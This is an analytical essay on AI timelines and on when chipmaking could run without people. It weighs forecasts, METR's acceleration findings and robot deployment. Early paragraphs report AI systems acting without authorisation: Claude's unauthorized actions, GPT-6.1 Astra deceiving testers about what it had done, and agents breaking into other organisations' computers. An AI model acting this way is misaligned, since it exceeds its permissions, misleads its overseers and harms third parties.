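Chip fabs provide the best argument that the limits will tighten. Intel gave its engineers less freedom partly because it had to compete. A process lasted only two to two and a half years, so months of poor yield after each transfer were a serious loss. As the technology became more complex, untested improvements became more dangerous, and the benefits of stricter control outweighed its drawbacks.

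AI laboratories have so far moved in the same direction. Anthropic paused some training even though it had earlier said it would not need to if its safety guardrails were followed, as Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. OpenAI also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to reporting quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said users would not have liked the model, so the decision may have been good business as well as cautious.

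AI laboratories differ from fabs in who pays for their mistakes. Intel pays for the wafers it ruins, but when an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, that organisation bears much of the damage. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A laboratory that counts only its own losses will set $D$ too low and check too little, unless customers, courts or governments make it pay for the rest.

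Fabs will therefore probably keep their approvals even if AI does most of the paperwork, since they bear the losses from a bad change themselves. At AI laboratories, keeping them depends more on whether rivals accept the same delays. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argued that Anthropic could hold back its next large model because it was ahead at the time, which suggests that a laboratory in second place would find this harder.

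OpenAI has since called for shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind. The proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or how a laboratory would pass it.

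## How long the limits are expected to last

Forecasts of when AI will no longer need people range from 2027 to the next century. Much of the spread exists because forecasters define success differently, and nearly all the early dates are for work done at a computer. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which assumes that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. The shared safety thresholds that OpenAI has proposed might slow it that much, which could change the dates.

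### What the forecasters count as success

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines one of the group's milestones, the automated coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In Cotra's terms, this is parity in programming alone. Two later milestones are a superhuman AI researcher, which could do all AI research without people, and AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

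In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier. According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the forecasters all thought in November that even the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

Other dates come from larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI academics in 2023. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast, and its date below is from July 2026. OpenAI's date is a target that the company may have chosen partly to motivate its staff.

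| Forecaster | Date or probability | What counts as success | Physical work included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, from thezvi | Likely in 2027 | AI can do all of AI research | No |
| AI Futures Project, from thezvi | 35% to 65% before 2028 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 (Lifland: mid-2030) | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | No |
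| Clark | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | A frontier model can train its successor on its own | No |
| OpenAI | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher that needs less supervision | No |
| Metaculus | October 2032 | AI passes a long conversation test and several exams, and assembles a model car | One task |
| Cotra | More likely than not within 10 years | AI could keep growing its own population if every person died | All of it |
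| AI Impacts | 2047 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | All of it |
| AI Impacts | 2116 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | All of it |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Very little |
| Lee | Median of 50 years | As for Cotra | All of it |

Answers to the AI Impacts survey varied greatly with the wording of the question. Machines that beat people at every task would presumably also beat them in every occupation, yet the median dates given for the two are 69 years apart, so neither date is a reliable guide to what AI academics expect.

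But definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's definition leaves out most physical work, yet its median is 18 years later than the one on Metaculus, where the definition includes a little physical work. The panel's median also assumes that AI will meet its definition before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Cotra and Lee use the same definition and still differ by about 40 years.

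Few of these forecasts cover chipmaking in much detail. Only Cotra and Lee consider AI production as a whole, and the AI Impacts questions include it only as part of all human work. The robot in the Metaculus question has to assemble a model car, which is far less demanding than resealing an etching chamber. No row has a separate date for a skilled trade such as equipment repair.

Cotra's and Redwood Research's median forecasts for parity in AI production (mid-2032 and late 2034, respectively) come closer, as do Samsung's and SK hynix's 2030 targets for more autonomous fabs.

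### What changed in November 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its dates mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

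In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that self-sustaining acceleration would require roughly that gain. But their calculation covered 16 points of progress on the Epoch index, and the newest models have presumably advanced further, so the gain per point would be smaller.

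Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, takes the report to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, according to Mother Jones. A doubling at one company is therefore weak evidence about the whole field.

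The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks are the wrong evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he instead uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own work. In these figures, AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He calculates that the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, overestimated such task lengths more than a hundredfold.

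A hundredfold gap is only about 6.6 doublings, which would take a little over two years if task lengths doubled every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than that rate between June and October 2026. If he is right only about today's level, a forecast of 2028 might become 2030. The delay could be much longer if he is also right about the growth rate, but a few months of data are not enough to establish a trend.

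He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed.

thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That seems a better reading of the evidence than the AI Futures Project's date, since one heavily redacted report moved Lifland's median from about 2030 to 2027.

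### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. Clark cites CORE-Bench, a test in which AI must reproduce a paper's results from its code. The best system scored about 21.5% on the hardest tasks in September 2024 and 95.5% in December 2025, when one of the test's creators declared it solved. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

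People who study AI acceleration closely made the same mistake. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance that benchmark trends would accelerate as they did.

Company targets have a mixed record. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company declared the goal met on time, though OpenAI itself decided what counted as an intern. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

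The timeline in *AI 2027* looks too slow, too fast or badly wrong depending on the measure. In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that real events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen about three years after it. By November, the group calculated that the speedup of research by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both estimates could be right, because the first covers many predictions and the second covers only one, but the November estimate depends on METR's findings.

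Kokotajlo's earlier forecasting record is better than most. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

The group's dates have moved a long way in both directions. In April 2025, Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at cognitive work was 2031. By November 2025 it was 2035, and a year later the group gave a 35% to 65% chance of such AI before 2028. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose dates were originally later than the group's, notes that the *AI 2027* team moved towards its position during 2025 before some of them moved back. Because these forecasts can shift by several years within twelve months, they are a poor basis for a precise plan.

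Physical technologies have more often been late, as Starship's delivery robots and Waymo's taxis were. But Lee chose these examples to support his argument, and the chip industry has counterexamples. TSMC's first Arizona fab started volume production about when the company originally planned, and ASML's output of EUV machines rose faster in 2026 than ASML had expected a year earlier.

The late projects needed a new kind of machine to work reliably in places its designers did not control, while TSMC and ASML were making more of something that already worked. Robot technicians would have to work reliably in such places before anyone could start making more of them.

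### A worked chain of dates

The table adds up the time needed for four steps to give a rough estimate of when the chip industry could become fully autonomous. AI has to become able to do all the desk work, someone has to develop robots for the physical work, factories have to build enough of them, and companies have to adapt or build the plants. The estimate starts at the end of 2026 and assumes that each step begins when the previous one ends.

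| Step | Quick case (years) | Slow case (years) |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do all the desk work | 2 | 10 |
| Robots that can do the physical work reliably | 2 | 20 |
| Building enough robots | 2 | 15 |
| Adapting or building the plants | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 50 |
| End date | 2034 | 2076 |

In the quick case, AI can do the desk work by the end of 2028. Clark puts the chance of automated AI research by then at about 60%. This case assumes Cotra is right that robots mainly lack good control, so developers need only two more years to solve that problem. Humanoid output doubles every year from the 200,000 a year that Epoch AI projects for the end of 2027, reaching 1.6 million a year by the end of 2030. Factories then build about 7 million more robots over the next two years, which should be enough if, as Cotra thinks, an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Epoch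 AI also allows about two years for upgrading a fab.

In the slow case, AI acquires the necessary cognitive abilities in ten years, which Lee can imagine happening. Robots then take 20 years to develop, roughly as long as self-driving cars have taken. Mass production takes another 15 years, the middle of Lee's range, and building a new fab takes five. The total of 50 years happens to equal Lee's median.

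Robots account for most of the difference between the quick and slow cases. Replacing the quick case's two robot steps with the slow case's raises the total from 8 years to 39. Changing only the date for desk work to the slow one raises it to 16 years, and changing only the date for plants raises it to 11. Even if AI could not do the desk work until 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's median, the quick case would take 30 years, still less than with slow robots.

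The steps can also overlap, since companies are already developing robots. If robot development starts now in both cases, the totals fall to 6 and 40 years. In the slow case, it then makes no difference whether AI can do the desk work in 2028 or 2046, because the robots are not ready until the end of 2046.

The limits could end sooner if AI sped up the development of robots, which is the point on which Cotra and Lee disagree most. Suppose half of the 20 years is design and programming and the other half is testing robots in real workplaces. If AI did the design and programming ten times faster, the total would fall to 11 years. Even if that work took no time, the testing would still take ten. To get near the quick case, AI would also have to shorten the testing, by learning from far fewer trials or from simulations that engineers can trust.

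The sum leaves out approvals, strikes, wars and material shortages, most of which would add time. It also assumes that autonomy requires robots, while Cotra thinks very capable AI might find another way. The mines and power plants that a fab relies on may need robots of their own, and the industry as a whole would not be autonomous until the slowest of these was.

### Signs to watch

Counting the people AI depends on, as Cotra proposes, would be the most direct measure of progress towards autonomy. She suggests mapping the whole chain of production, from power plants to fabs, and asking how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. She guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today. A fall below a million over the next few years would support her forecast, while Lee's would be supported if the number stayed in the tens of millions even as AI systems became far more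 capable.

Employment figures would not be a good substitute, because a growing industry may hire more people even as it becomes able to run with fewer. It would be better to ask each company how small a crew could keep an existing plant running for several years, including repairs. A fab with 2,000 employees might manage with 500, and the smaller number belongs in Cotra's count.

Narrower signs will be available sooner:

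- OpenAI's data on real tasks. If the task length at 80% success doubles every four months, it will rise from Naam's 16 minutes to about two hours in a year. Meeting that pace would support the early dates for AI research, and staying below half an hour would support Naam.
- Acceleration at other laboratories. A twofold speed-up at OpenAI or Google, with data that outsiders could check, would support the AI Futures Project. If only Anthropic reported one, spending and catching up with rivals would be likelier explanations.
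- Automated training by the end of 2028. Clark has said that if no frontier model can train its successor by then, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. A miss would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's slower account, at least until someone fixed it.
- The number of humanoids in paid work, and how long they run between repairs. Rapid growth in both would favour Cotra, while a boom in fixed robots with few humanoids would favour Lee.
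- Repairs in fabs. Samsung plans to put robots into its fabs from 2028. If they completed nearly all maintenance jobs unaided within a couple of years, the slow case's 20 years would be far too long. If technicians still had to finish one job in ten, Lee's warning about the last 1% would look mild.
- New capacity and new processes. ASML shipping well over 110 EUV machines in 2028 would be evidence against the Samsung engineer's view that fabrication has to grow slowly. So would a new process that reached good yield with a fraction of the usual test wafers.

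Evidence from AI laboratories will arrive first, and all of it could support the early dates while the number of people needed to run a fab hardly changed. That evidence would settle only the first of the four steps in the worked chain.
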